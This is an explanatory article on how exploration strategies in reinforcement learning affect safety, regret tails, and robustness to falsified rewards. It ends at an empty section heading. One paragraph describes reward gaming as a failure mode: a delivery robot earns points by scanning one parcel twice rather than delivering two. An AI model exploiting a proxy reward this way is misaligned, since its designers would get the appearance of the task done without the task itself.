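# How exploration strategies affect the safety and reliability of reinforcement learning agents

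## Exploration, regret and irreversible mistakes

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by acting. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a number, the reward, that scores the result. The agent chooses actions using a rule called its policy, and it learns by changing the policy to collect more reward over time. It gathers its own data instead of being given correct answers, so what it can learn depends on which parts of the environment it has visited. Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, note that an agent that visits only a limited part of its environment will have limited knowledge and therefore make worse decisions.

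Exploration means choosing actions for what they may reveal, not only for the reward the agent currently expects from them. Exploitation means choosing whatever looks best on present evidence. An agent under-explores if it settles on a behaviour before trying a better one within reach, and over-explores if it loses more from its trials than it gains from their results. In a simulator, the agent loses only reward. A robot or a medical system can also break something or hurt someone during a trial, and some of that harm is permanent.

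### Bandits and regret

The multi-armed bandit problem reduces exploration to a repeated choice. It is named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit", but its original motivation was medical, as Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi recount in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012). A doctor must decide which of several treatments for a disease to give the next patient. The problem has K options, called arms, and T rounds. In each round the agent picks an arm and receives a reward between 0 and 1, drawn at random from that arm's distribution, which does not change over time or with the agent's choices. The agent does not see what rewards the other arms would have given.

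Regret is the reward lost, over a whole run, compared with always choosing the best arm. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) defines it as

R(T) = M × T − Σ μ(aₜ),

where M is the average reward of the best arm, aₜ is the arm chosen in round t, μ(aₜ) is that arm's average reward, and the sum runs over all T rounds. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi also write its average as a sum over arms: the gap between each arm and the best one, times the expected number of plays of that arm. If the best arm succeeds 60% of the time and the other 40%, an agent that plays the worse arm 50 times has a regret of 50 × 0.2 = 10 successes.

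Theorists care mainly about how regret grows with T. If it grows in proportion to T, the agent keeps losing at the same average rate, but if it grows more slowly, the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. Regret varies from run to run because the rewards, and often the agent's choices, are random. The usual guarantees cover average regret, not how bad the worst runs are.

### Three ways to explore, on the same two arms

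An example in *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) shows how the main exploration rules differ. Two of its arms are A, with 600 successes in 1,000 trials, and B, with two successes in five. Their observed averages are 0.6 and 0.4, but B has had so few trials that its true success rate could well be higher than A's.

A greedy agent, which does not explore, plays the arm with the better average. It keeps choosing A, whose average hardly changes after so many trials, and never tries B a sixth time. If B's true rate is 0.8, the agent gives up an average of 0.2 successes in every later round. Greedy choice can also go wrong from the start. Russo and colleagues describe three arms with success rates of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, each with an initial estimate of 0.5. Two early successes on the worst arm raise its estimate above the others. Further plays average 0.7, which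 keeps its estimate the highest, so the agent continues to choose it. The agent may also abandon the best arm after a poor result on the first pull. *A survey on multi-player bandits* (2022) gives this as the reason the greedy rule's regret generally grows in proportion to T.

An epsilon-greedy agent plays the arm that looks best with probability 1 − ε and picks an arm uniformly at random with probability ε. At ε = 0.1, arm B gets 5% of the rounds. The agent will eventually find out whether B is good, but it keeps playing B at the same rate even after B has failed a thousand times. Regret therefore still grows linearly when ε is constant. The usual remedy, given in *Online Learning* (2018), is to lower ε towards zero during the run.

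Upper confidence bound (UCB) methods explore by optimism rather than at random. For each arm, the agent computes the highest average that is plausible given the data, then plays the arm with the largest value. In *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, this value is the observed average plus √(2 ln T / n), where n is the number of times that arm has been tried. Over T = 10,000 rounds, the added margin is about 0.14 for A and 1.92 for B, so the agent plays B, which scores 2.32 against A's 0.74. If B keeps succeeding 40% of the time, its margin shrinks with each trial, and the agent first returns to A after about 160 trials of B. By the end of the run, B has had roughly 310 trials, and the agent has lost about 60 successes compared with playing A throughout. Over the same remaining rounds, epsilon-greedy with ε = 0.1 would have played B about 450 times and lost about 90 successes. If B's true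 rate had been 0.8, playing it for the rest of the run would have gained about 1,800 successes over staying with A.

Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, chooses arms at random, with probabilities that depend on the evidence so far. The agent keeps a probability distribution over each arm's true success rate. For arms that either succeed or fail, a convenient distribution is the beta, which has two counters, α and β. Both start at 1, and each success adds one to α and each failure adds one to β. Arm A's counters are now (601, 401), which give a narrow peak near 0.6, and arm B's are (3, 4), which give a wide hump. In each round the agent draws one success rate from each distribution and plays the arm with the higher draw. Russo and colleagues calculate that it plays A with probability of about 0.82 and B with about 0.18, which are also the probabilities, given the data so far, that each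 arm is the best. If B keeps failing, the agent plays it less often. Thompson sampling almost never plays another arm in their example, which has 400 successes in 1,000 trials, whereas epsilon-greedy would give that arm as many exploratory trials as B.

These differences affect how fast regret grows. In a simple scheme, the agent tries each of two arms N times, then commits to the one with the better average for the rest of the T rounds. The trials add at most N to regret. The estimates can still be wrong by an amount of order √(ln T / N), so committing to the wrong arm adds about that much regret in each remaining round. Raising N increases the regret from the trials but reduces the regret from a wrong commitment. The two balance when N is of order T^(2/3), ignoring a logarithmic factor, and total regret is then of that order too. Epsilon-greedy achieves the same rate if ε falls as one over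 the cube root of the round number. UCB and Thompson sampling do better because they try arms less often once the data make them unlikely to be the best. *Can large language models explore in-context?* (2024) gives their regret as of order √(K T ln T) for K arms. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, logarithms and the number of arms, that is a regret of 1,000 rather than 10,000.

These results assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1, which matters for safety because it means the agent can lose at most 1 on any pull. The confidence bounds occasionally fail, but the proofs can neglect those cases because they are very improbable and the loss even then cannot exceed T. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) points to bounded rewards as the condition that makes every error in a bandit recoverable, meaning that the agent can eventually make up for any early mistakes. The model therefore excludes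 any arm whose first pull might destroy the agent.

### When actions change the state

In most practical problems, an action also changes the situation in which the agent acts next. The standard model is the Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions and, for each state and action, a reward and a probability distribution over next states. "Markov" means that this distribution depends only on the current state and action. The agent aims to maximise the expected sum of rewards, often with a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. Amin and colleagues point out that exploration has a larger effect here than in a bandit, because an action determines what the agent can observe later.

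Epsilon-greedy carries over without change, with the agent occasionally taking a random action in each state. Amin and colleagues class this as undirected exploration because it uses no knowledge of what the agent has yet to learn. They warn that it can lengthen training and that it raises safety problems, particularly in robotics, because the agent may randomly select the same unsafe actions repeatedly. It also fails when reward is rare. If a reward requires ten correct moves in a row, with four actions to choose from each time, an agent acting at random will reach it about once in a million attempts.

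Directed methods steer the agent towards what it does not yet know, and many of them do so with intrinsic reward, a reward that the agent computes for itself. Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the signal from which the agent learns as

total reward = task reward + weight × intrinsic reward.

The weight on the intrinsic reward sets how strongly the agent seeks out the unfamiliar, and designers can reduce it during training. The intrinsic reward can take several forms. A novelty bonus rewards the agent for reaching states it has seldom visited. A prediction-error bonus rewards it when the next state differs from its model's prediction, which can keep it occupied with unpredictable noise. An empowerment bonus rewards it for being in states where its actions strongly influence what happens next.

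Information gain pays the agent for observations that change its beliefs about the environment, where "beliefs" means the probabilities it assigns to rival hypotheses. Its size is the divergence of the updated beliefs from the earlier ones:

information gain = Σ q(h) log₂ [q(h) / p(h)],

where p(h) is the probability of hypothesis h before the observation, q(h) is its probability afterwards, and the sum runs over all hypotheses. Suppose the agent gives equal odds to two hypotheses about a door, that it is locked and that it is open. Trying the handle settles the matter and yields a gain of 1 bit. A glimpse that moves the odds to 90:10 yields about 0.53 bits, and an observation that leaves them at 50:50 yields nothing. Caron and colleagues define the gain as a fall in uncertainty, which comes to the same quantity once one averages over the possible observations. They prove that such a bonus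 converges to zero as the agent becomes sufficiently certain about its environment.

That property matters because a bonus changes the problem the agent is solving. Caron and colleagues warn that a persistent bonus may bias the trained policy away from the best solution to the task. Suppose one routine earns a task reward of 1 per step, and another earns 0.7 plus a steady intrinsic reward of 0.5. If the intrinsic reward has a weight of 1, the second routine totals 1.2 and the agent will learn it, even though it is worse at the task. If the weight is 0.5, the second routine totals 0.95 and the agent will learn the first.

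### Traps and ergodicity

A trap is a state, or a set of states, from which the agent cannot get back to the rest of its environment. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) show how traps affect learning with a problem they call "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high reward for ever, the other to low reward for ever, and the agent cannot know in advance which is which. If the rewards are 1 and 0 and both arrangements are equally likely, the expected regret over T rounds is T/2 whatever rule the agent follows, because it can find out which action is better only by taking one, and it cannot then switch. Optimism worked well for arm B because the agent could always correct its estimate in a later round.

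Most theory of exploration excludes irreversible mistakes by assuming that the environment is ergodic. Moldovan and Abbeel's *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012) uses this term to mean that the agent can reach any state from any other by following a suitable policy. The agent can then explore simply by favouring states it has rarely visited. Moldovan and Abbeel complain that authors present ergodicity as a harmless technicality when it rarely holds in interesting practical problems. For example, a robot helicopter that is learning to fly cannot recover on its own after a crash. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) concludes that an ergodic environment contains no real danger, since the agent can recover from every mistake.

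The assumption can also enter through the way researchers set up training or measure success. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives the example of Atari video games, a common test for learning agents. An agent that loses a game simply starts again, so it has little incentive to be careful. Plaut and colleagues describe a subtler case, in which some theorists define regret by comparing the agent with an ideal policy only on the states the agent reaches. By that measure, an agent that has fallen into Hell incurs no further regret, because every action there is equally good.

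Averages can also hide the risk of ruin. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for a related property of rewards, that the average over many runs equals the long-run average within a single run. In its example of a failure, a delivery robot earns 100 points per delivery and loses one point per time step. A direct route takes ten steps but passes through a crowd, where someone has a 1% chance of destroying the robot on each trip. A safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route averages about 89 points per trip and the safe one 80, so an agent that maximises the average for a single trip takes the direct route. It will complete 99 deliveries, on average, before it is destroyed, and earn about 8,900 points in total. A robot on the safe route passes that total on its 112th trip and can keep earning. The same arithmetic applies to exploration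 whenever each random trial carries a fixed chance of ruin, however small.

Plaut and colleagues group the ways around the Heaven or Hell problem into three: assume that all errors are recoverable, give the agent enough prior knowledge to avoid disaster, or let it ask for help. Their own algorithm asks a mentor for the right action in unfamiliar states and follows what it has learned in familiar ones, assuming that knowledge transfers between similar states. They prove that the agent's shortfall against the mentor and its number of questions both grow more slowly than T, even with traps and infinitely many states. But the guarantee weakens quickly as n, the number of dimensions needed to describe a state, increases. The exponent in the regret bound is (2n+1)/(2n+2), which is about 0.95 at ten dimensions, close to the exponent of 1 for an agent that never improves.

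### Three different failures

Exploration can go wrong in ways that need different remedies. An agent may do damage while it learns, even if its final policy is excellent. Safe exploration methods try to avoid unacceptable outcomes during training as well as after it. An agent may also do no damage and still end with a poor policy, as when the greedy agent stays with arm A forever. Caution can make this second problem worse, because better behaviour may require actions that the agent is unwilling to try.

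The learned policy may also do something nobody intended, because the reward is a proxy, or approximate measure, for what the designers want. If the delivery robot earns points whenever its scanner registers a parcel at a doorstep, it can earn as many points by scanning one parcel twice as by delivering two. Wider exploration does not prevent this and makes the agent more likely to discover the trick. An agent can fail in this way without harming anything during training and with very low regret, because regret is calculated only from the reward the designers specified.

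### Cliff walking

Cliff walking, a standard textbook exercise, shows how poorly the quality of the final policy can reflect the damage done in training. *LEARN_CW_Script* (Weatherwax, 2007) implements it on a grid of four rows and twelve columns. The agent starts in the bottom left corner and has to reach the bottom right, and the ten squares between them are a cliff. It can move up, down, left or right, and loses 1 point per move, or 100 if it steps onto the cliff, which also sends it back to the start. The shortest route goes up one square, right along the edge of the cliff and down to the goal, which takes 13 moves. Going round by the top row takes 17.

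The agent uses epsilon-greedy exploration with ε = 0.1. On the edge route, it takes ten steps from squares directly above the cliff. It acts at random on 10% of these steps, and one random action in four is a step down, so the chance of a fall is 2.5% per step. Over ten steps, the chance of at least one fall is 1 − 0.975¹⁰, or about 22%. Random moves at the start square and steps that the agent has to repeat add a little to this. With a penalty of 100 points per fall, the edge route loses an average of more than 20 points per crossing to falls and saves four points by taking fewer moves.

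Two classic algorithms respond differently to this risk. Both keep an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that will follow if the agent takes action a in state s, and both adjust it after every step towards a target made of the reward r just received and the estimate for the next state s′:

- Q-learning target: r + the highest Q(s′, a) over all actions a
- SARSA target: r + Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent actually takes next

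SARSA stands for state, action, reward, state, action. Its target differs from Q-learning's only when the next action is exploratory.

From a square on the edge, the best next action is to walk right, and Q-learning's target always uses that action. A random step over the cliff lowers the estimate for stepping down but does not change the estimate for walking right. The values are therefore those of an agent that never takes random steps. Q-learning learns the edge route, which is the best policy for such an agent, but the actual agent keeps falling because it still takes random steps. In SARSA, a′ is sometimes the step down, and its penalty of 100 lowers the estimates for the moves that led to the edge. SARSA therefore learns a longer route through the upper part of the grid. Over the 500 episodes of the textbook run, it collects more reward per episode than Q-learning, although Q-learning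 has learned the values of the optimal policy.

The ranking reverses if the designers switch exploration off after training. Moves are deterministic, so the Q-learning agent now walks the edge in 13 moves and never falls. The SARSA agent still takes its detour to avoid slips that no longer happen, and scores a few points lower. If ε instead decreases gradually to zero while learning continues, the random falls disappear from SARSA's targets too, and both algorithms converge on the shortest route.

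In this exercise, a fall only lowers the agent's score. If a fall were irreversible, about 8% of agents walking along the edge with ε = 0.1 would survive ten crossings. SARSA would help little, because it learns to avoid the cliff from its own falls.

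## Bandit algorithms tuned for low average regret and their rare large losses

Even in a bandit problem, which has no cliffs or traps, an agent can lose a great deal if it gives up on the best arm early and takes a very long time to try it again. If such runs are rare, they hardly change the average regret. In *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*, Fan and Glynn (2023) proved that the algorithms with the lowest possible average regret must have a heavy-tailed regret distribution, meaning that very large losses are rare but far more likely than under a bell curve.

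### The lower limit on average regret

The regret of order √T in the previous section is a guarantee for the hardest set of arms at each T. For any fixed set of arms, a good algorithm's regret eventually grows only in proportion to ln T. In 1985 Lai and Robbins proved a limit on how slow this growth can be. Their bound applies to "consistent" algorithms, meaning those whose expected number of plays of each worse arm grows more slowly than any power of T, whatever the arms' averages. This condition excludes rules such as "always play arm 1", which has no regret if arm 1 happens to be the best. A consistent algorithm must play a worse arm i, on average, at least about

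ln T / d(μᵢ, μ*)

times, where μᵢ is that arm's average reward and μ* is the best arm's. The d is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the same quantity that defines information gain, here with natural logarithms. It measures how much evidence one reward from arm i provides, on average, against the hypothesis that the arm is as good as the best one. For Gaussian (bell-curve) rewards with variance σ², d equals the squared gap between the two averages divided by 2σ². Arms that are close together therefore take many plays to tell apart.

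Fan and Glynn call an algorithm "optimized" if it reaches this bound exactly. Thompson sampling and KL-UCB both do so for several standard types of reward. KL-UCB is a version of UCB that uses d to calculate the highest plausible average reward for each arm.

Suppose two arms have Gaussian rewards with variance 1 and averages of 0.5 and 0, and the agent plays a million times. Then d is 0.125 and ln T is 13.8, so an optimized algorithm plays the worse arm about 110 times. Each of those plays loses 0.5 on average, so the typical regret is about 55. A limit theorem from Fan and Glynn's earlier work implies that regret in ordinary runs varies around this value with a standard deviation of about 21.

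### How the best arm gets lost

The main theorem shows that for an optimized algorithm with Gaussian rewards, and for most other continuous distributions, the probability that regret exceeds x falls only roughly as 1/x, up to losses that are a fixed fraction of T. In the example, the chance of a regret above 100,000 is therefore about one in 100,000. If regret followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 21, such a loss would lie more than 4,700 standard deviations from the average and would in effect never happen.

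These large losses usually occur when the best arm happens to give poor rewards the first few times the agent plays it. The agent then ranks it below the others and rarely plays it, so the low estimate goes uncorrected for a long time. Theorists had suspected this for years, and Fan and Glynn proved it using change of measure, a technique that compares the real arms with a hypothetical pair.

In the imaginary pair, the first arm's average is −m instead of 0.5, which makes it worse than the second arm. An optimized algorithm that faces this pair plays the first arm only about 2 ln T / m² times and spends nearly all its other rounds on the second. That is the right behaviour for the imaginary pair. But the real first arm can also, by chance, produce a short run of rewards that look like draws from the imaginary one. The algorithm has only the rewards to go on, so it again settles on the second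 arm, and now it loses 0.5 per round. The probability that n real rewards look like draws with an average of −m is about exp(−n(m + 0.5)²/2). Substituting n = 2 ln T / m² gives

T^(−((m + 0.5)/m)²).

The exponent is −4 for m = 0.5 and about −1.56 for m = 2, and it approaches −1 as m grows. Each value of m describes one way for the disaster to happen, so the total probability cannot be much smaller than the probability of the most likely way, which is close to 1/T.

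Overrating a worse arm is much less dangerous than underrating the best one. The agent keeps playing an arm that it overrates, so the arm's lucky results would have to continue for a number of plays proportional to T, and the probability of that falls exponentially with T. Underrating the best arm takes bad luck on only about ln T plays. The probability of that falls exponentially with ln T, which means it falls only as a power of T. Fan and Glynn also show that in runs with large regret, the observed averages of the worse arms are close to their true values.

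By Markov's inequality, the probability that regret exceeds x is at most the average regret divided by x, so optimized algorithms with Gaussian rewards have about the heaviest tail that their low average allows. The average of squared regret, which gives large losses more weight, grows almost in proportion to T rather than as a power of ln T.

The tail result gives only a rough scale for the probability of a large loss, and only for sufficiently long runs. It states that the logarithm of the probability divided by the logarithm of x tends to −1, which allows large constant factors. These factors matter in the example, where the agent has to play the worse arm more than 200,000 times to lose 100,000. With Gaussian rewards of variance 1, KL-UCB in its simplest form adds √(2 ln t / n) to the average of an arm with n plays by round t. Such a loss is most likely to happen when the better arm's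 first reward is below about −4.9. That is 5.4 standard deviations below the arm's average and has a probability of about three in 100 million, so 1/x overstates the probability of the loss a few hundredfold. The approximation is better for arms whose average rewards are closer together. In Fan and Glynn's simulations with a gap of 0.1, the exponents came close to the predicted values within 7,000 plays.

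Regret has a somewhat lighter tail when each arm either succeeds or fails, because the best arm can do no worse than fail every time. For success rates of 0.6 and 0.4, the rates of arms A and B in the previous section, the formula for KL-UCB gives a tail probability that falls roughly as x^(−1.8). The exponent approaches −1 as the two rates approach each other.

These exact results cover families of distributions that are fully determined by their average. *Regret Tail Characterization of Optimal Bandit Algorithms with Generic Rewards* (Panda and Agrawal, April 2026) extends the analysis to much broader classes, including all distributions on a known bounded range and heavy-tailed distributions for which the designer knows only a limit on a certain average size. It generalises KL-UCB to these classes, proves that the algorithm still reaches the lowest possible average regret, and shows that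 the probability of regret above x falls at least about as fast as 1/x. Markov's inequality already implies this for the largest losses, but the new bound also covers moderate losses and gives steeper rates for the third-best arm and below, which the agent overplays only if it underrates several better arms at once.

Panda and Agrawal find the exact exponent when rewards can take only a known, finite set of values, such as ratings from one to five stars. For the two broader classes, a gap remains between the upper and lower bounds. Both lack discrimination equivalence, a property that Gaussian rewards have. A class has this property if, for any two arms, some distribution worse than both is almost as hard to distinguish from the better arm as from the worse one. In the imaginary pair above, this corresponds to a very large m, which makes the difference between 0 and 0.5 negligible.

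### Paying for a lighter tail

Fan and Glynn reduce the risk with a small change to KL-UCB, dividing d by 1 + b when calculating the highest plausible average, where b is a positive number the designer chooses. For Gaussian rewards, this widens every margin by a factor of √(1 + b). The agent then plays the worse arms 1 + b times as often on average, and the probability of a regret above x falls roughly as x^(−(1+b)) or faster. With b = 1, the typical regret in the example rises from about 55 to about 110, while the estimated probability of a regret above 100,000 falls from one in 100,000 to one in 10 billion.

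Fan and Glynn prove that any algorithm whose tail is this light across a whole class of problems must have an average regret at least 1 + b times the Lai-Robbins bound. *Reliable Scale-Free Bandits via Empirical Likelihood* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for forced exploration, in which the agent makes a set number of trials whatever the results so far. In that paper, regret beyond the budget for forced trials has a tail of at most about exp(−c × g(x)), where g sets the budget and c is a constant. If g is a multiple of the logarithm, the tail is a power of x, and a budget that grows faster gives a lighter tail. The paper also constructs a Gaussian problem in which no policy with the same average number of plays of the worse arm can make the failure rarer.

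If only the average loss matters, the extra exploration is not worthwhile, because a one-in-100,000 chance of losing 100,000 adds 1 to that average, while doubling exploration adds about 55. The extra exploration makes sense if one very large loss is worse than many small ones with the same total. Panda and Agrawal give the example of a clinical trial, where a run with very high regret could mean that many patients receive the inferior treatment.

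A similar choice arises when actions change the state. *Tail Distribution of Regret in Optimistic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) analyses optimistic learning agents in finite-state Markov decision processes. A parameter in its algorithms balances average regret against the range of losses over which the probability of a larger loss falls as quickly as in the tail of a bell curve.

### Wrong assumptions about the rewards

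The discussion so far has assumed that the algorithm's assumptions about the rewards are correct. KL-UCB for Gaussian rewards requires their variance as an input. If the designer sets it too low, the algorithm explores too little, because bad luck of a given size is more common than its margins allow for. Fan and Glynn show that if the algorithm assumes a variance of σ² and the true variance is σ₀², the exponent of the regret tail changes from −1 to −σ²/σ₀².

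Even slightly underestimating the variance makes the tail so heavy that average regret no longer grows logarithmically. Suppose the true standard deviation is twice what the designer assumed, so the variance is four times as large. The exponent is then −1/4, and the expected number of plays of the worse arm grows at least about as fast as T^(3/4). Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, that is about 32,000 plays instead of 110. As the true variance increases further, the growth approaches the linear rate of a greedy agent.

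Correlation over time has a similar effect, even if the algorithm assumes the correct variance. When each reward tends to resemble the one before, a poor first result makes a poor second result more likely, so a few plays provide less information than the algorithm assumes. Fan and Glynn model this with rewards that carry over a fraction β of the previous reward's deviation from the average. The tail exponent is then at least −(1 − β)/(1 + β), and their simulations suggest that this value is exact. At β = 0.5 it is −1/3, and the expected number of plays of the worse arm over T rounds grows at least about as fast as T^(2/3), which is 10,000 when T is a million.

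If the designer knows that rewards lie between 0 and 1, the version of KL-UCB for success-or-failure arms is safe when the variance is wrong, but not when rewards are correlated over time. In one of Fan and Glynn's examples, the best arm succeeds 80% of the time and the second-best 70%. The exponent is −1.34 when results are independent. If the best arm succeeds 87.5% of the time after a success and 50% after a failure, its overall rate is still 80%, but the exponent is −0.58.

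The extra exploration that lightens the tail also protects against these errors. With Gaussian rewards, average regret stays logarithmic as long as the true variance is at most 1 + b times the assumed one, so doubling exploration allows for a variance twice as large as expected. Fan and Glynn have no such proof for the correlated Gaussian rewards, but choosing b to suit β restored the intended tail in simulations. At β = 0.45, this took about 2.9 times the usual exploration. The designer has to choose b before the run, which means guessing how wrong the assumptions might be.

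### Rewards that someone has falsified

An attacker can deliberately cause the kind of bad start that would otherwise take bad luck. *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) studies an attacker who sees which arm the agent has played and can change the reward before the agent receives it. The attacker wants the agent to play a particular worse arm, the target arm, but does not know any arm's true average reward. The attacker leaves the target arm's rewards unchanged and, whenever the agent plays a different arm, subtracts just enough from the reward to keep that arm's observed average safely below the target arm's.

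The attacker needs to subtract only a small total from the other arms' rewards because the agent soon rarely plays those arms. Over T rounds, UCB, or epsilon-greedy with ε falling as one over the round number, plays them only about ln T times, and the total the attacker must subtract grows at about the same rate. Raising the target arm's rewards instead would require a total increase proportional to T, because the attacker would have to add to the reward in almost every round.

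In one simulation, an epsilon-greedy agent played the worse of two arms in six of 10,000 rounds without the attack and in 9,994 with it. A UCB agent played the worse arm in 156 of ten million rounds without the attack and in all but two with it. Jun and colleagues assume that the attacker can subtract any amount from a reward. If rewards must stay between 0 and 1, each false reward does less damage and the attacker needs more of them.

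Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, look for a defence in that bounded case. One of their examples is click fraud, in which bots repeatedly make a rival's advertisement appear and never click on it, so that it looks unprofitable. They also mention innocent causes, such as building work that makes a restaurant less pleasant for a while. They measure corruption by C, the sum over all rounds of the largest change to any arm's reward. The adversary knows the probability that the agent will play each arm, but has to choose the changes before the agent picks an arm.

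Active arm elimination is a close relative of UCB. The agent plays the arms in rotation and drops an arm once its range of plausible averages lies wholly below another arm's. In a run of T rounds, an adversary who corrupts only the first few, on the order of ln T, can make the agent drop the best arm for good. The simplest defence is to add C/n to the margin of error of an arm with n plays, where C is the total corruption, so that the agent drops nothing until it has enough data to outweigh the possible corruption. This requires an upper limit on C in advance, and the wider margin increases regret even if nobody interferes.

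The second algorithm by Lykouris and colleagues runs a fast and a slow copy of arm elimination. In each round the agent uses the slow copy with probability 1/C, where C is the total corruption. The slow copy therefore receives only about one unit of corruption on average, however the adversary spreads it. When the slow copy drops an arm, the fast copy drops it too. The final version has about log T copies, each used half as often as the one before, and does not need to know C. Lykouris and colleagues prove that its regret without corruption is of order (ln T)² instead of ln T. With corruption, the bound is larger by a factor of about K × C, where K is the number of arms, so 100 units of corruption on two arms could multiply the regret by about 200.

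Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019), in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, replaced this multiplication with an addition. Their algorithm, BARBAR ("Bad Arms get Recourse"), never drops an arm. It works in epochs of increasing length and estimates each arm's gap from the previous epoch alone. It then plays each arm a number of times proportional to the inverse square of its estimated gap, with the plays in random order. Poor-looking arms still get some plays in every epoch, and the influence of early corruption fades as the epochs grow longer. The regret is of order K × C plus roughly what the agent would have lost without corruption.

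The extra exploration can still take many rounds. With two arms, a million rounds and up to a 1% chance that the guarantee fails, the constants in Gupta and colleagues' algorithm make the agent play each arm about 10,600 times in the first epoch alone. Those constants were chosen for the proof, and a practical version would use smaller ones.

Lykouris and colleagues prove that no algorithm with logarithmic regret on honest data can avoid some loss in proportion to C. Their proof relies on the same scarcity of trials that makes the tail heavy. An algorithm with logarithmic regret plays an arm that looks worse so rarely that there must be a long stretch of rounds in which it tries that arm only a handful of times. An adversary who corrupts the rewards before that stretch can make the best arm look worse, and the agent then tries it too few times to discover the mistake until the stretch is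 over.

An adversary is harder to resist when it sees the agent's choice before changing the reward, as Jun and colleagues' attacker does. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (2026) cites a proof that regret against such an adversary must be at least of order K × C, because random choice no longer hides the agent's next play. According to *Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption* (2026), the standard benchmark is now a corruption term that adds to regret instead of multiplying it. Researchers have since reached this benchmark in contextual bandits, where the agent sees information about each case before choosing. Variety among the cases can sometimes make deliberate exploration unnecessary in this setting. *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* (2026) reports a bound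 of order √T + C, ignoring logarithms, for Markov decision processes in which an adversary also corrupts how the state changes.

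## Contextual bandits in which little or no exploration is needed

In a contextual bandit, the agent sees the features of each case, such as a patient's age, weight and test results, before it picks an arm. The best arm can differ from patient to patient, so regret is measured against the best arm for each case. If the features vary enough, the agent may not need to explore deliberately.

Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017), in *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*, use the standard linear model. Each arm has its own weights, and the arm's average reward for a patient is the sum of the patient's features, each multiplied by the arm's weight for that feature. The agent estimates each arm's weights by least-squares regression on the patients who have already received that arm. A greedy agent then gives each new patient the arm with the highest predicted reward.

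### How a greedy agent gets stuck

In *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025) recall the classic failure without contextual features, in which a bad first result makes a greedy agent permanently abandon the better of two arms. If the arms have success rates of 0.6 and 0.4, there is a 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% chance that the better arm fails on its first trial and the worse arm succeeds on its first. The agent then chooses the worse arm in every later round, losing an average of 0.2 successes per round.

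An agent that never explores can abandon a good arm even when it observes features. Suppose there are two arms and one feature x between −1 and 1, and each arm's average reward is a constant plus a slope times x. After a few unlucky results, the good arm's predicted reward may be lower than the other arm's at every value of x. The agent then never chooses the good arm, so it gets no new data to correct the prediction.

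Slivkins and colleagues found the exact condition for this failure when the agent chooses among a finite set of hypotheses about the rewards. They call a false hypothesis a decoy if it makes a worse arm look best but predicts that arm's average reward correctly. An agent that believes a decoy plays the worse arm and gets the average reward it expects, so it has no reason to change its belief. A greedy agent that starts with one sample of each arm has some chance of playing the wrong arm forever if a decoy exists, but its regret grows only logarithmically if none does. For example, there is no decoy if the agent knows that the success rates of two arms add up to 1, because finding that one arm succeeds 40% of the time reveals that the other succeeds 60%.

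In linear bandits without contexts, Slivkins and colleagues find decoys for almost all sets of weights. Linear contextual bandits have no decoys if the features vary enough, but can have them if the features vary in too few dimensions. Greedy choice also fails in almost all problems where the agent knows only that similar cases have similar rewards, since the agent then learns little about one kind of patient from results on very different patients. The theorem shows only that the chance of getting stuck is above zero, and that chance can be very small.

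### How varied patients replace experiments

Bastani and colleagues prove that a greedy agent with two arms needs no exploration if the features satisfy a condition they call covariate diversity. The idea is easiest to see with one feature x, spread evenly between −1 and 1, and rewards equal to a slope times x with no constant. The agent gives arm 1 to a patient if

(estimated slope of arm 1 − estimated slope of arm 2) × x > 0.

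The agent gives arm 1 to half of all patients, whatever its estimates are. Bad luck can make it choose the wrong half, but both arms keep receiving patients with varied values of x, so the regression corrects the slope estimates.

With several features, the condition is that for every direction u,

smallest eigenvalue of E[X Xᵀ · 1(X·u ≥ 0)] ≥ λ₀ > 0,

where X is the patient's list of features and the indicator 1(·) equals 1 if the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. If u is the difference between the two arms' estimated weights, the indicator selects the patients who get arm 1. The smallest eigenvalue measures how much these patients reveal about the combination of weights on which they provide the least information. In the one-feature example, λ₀ is 1/6. Features that follow a bell curve centred on zero and cut off at some distance also satisfy the condition, as do independent yes-or-no features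 coded as +1 and −1.

The regret bound follows from how fast the estimates improve. After t rounds, their errors are of order 1/√t, so the agent chooses wrongly only for patients whose two predicted rewards differ by about that much or less. Bastani and colleagues assume that the share of such patients is at most of order 1/√t. The expected loss in round t is then of order 1/√t × 1/√t = 1/t, which adds up to order ln T over T rounds. No algorithm can achieve slower growth in this setting, so greedy choice is "rate-optimal". But the constant in the bound is proportional to 1/λ₀², so the guarantee is weak if the features vary little in some direction.

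The proof does not allow a constant term in the rewards, because an arm with a low enough constant can look worse for every patient. It also fails with three arms. If their estimated slopes are −1, 0 and 1, the agent gives the first arm to patients with negative x and the third to patients with positive x. No patient gets the second arm, even if its true slope is 2. A greedy agent may still succeed in such problems, and Bastani and colleagues show that the chance of success they can guarantee is higher with less noise, fewer arms and more initial samples.

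### Exploring only when the data run short

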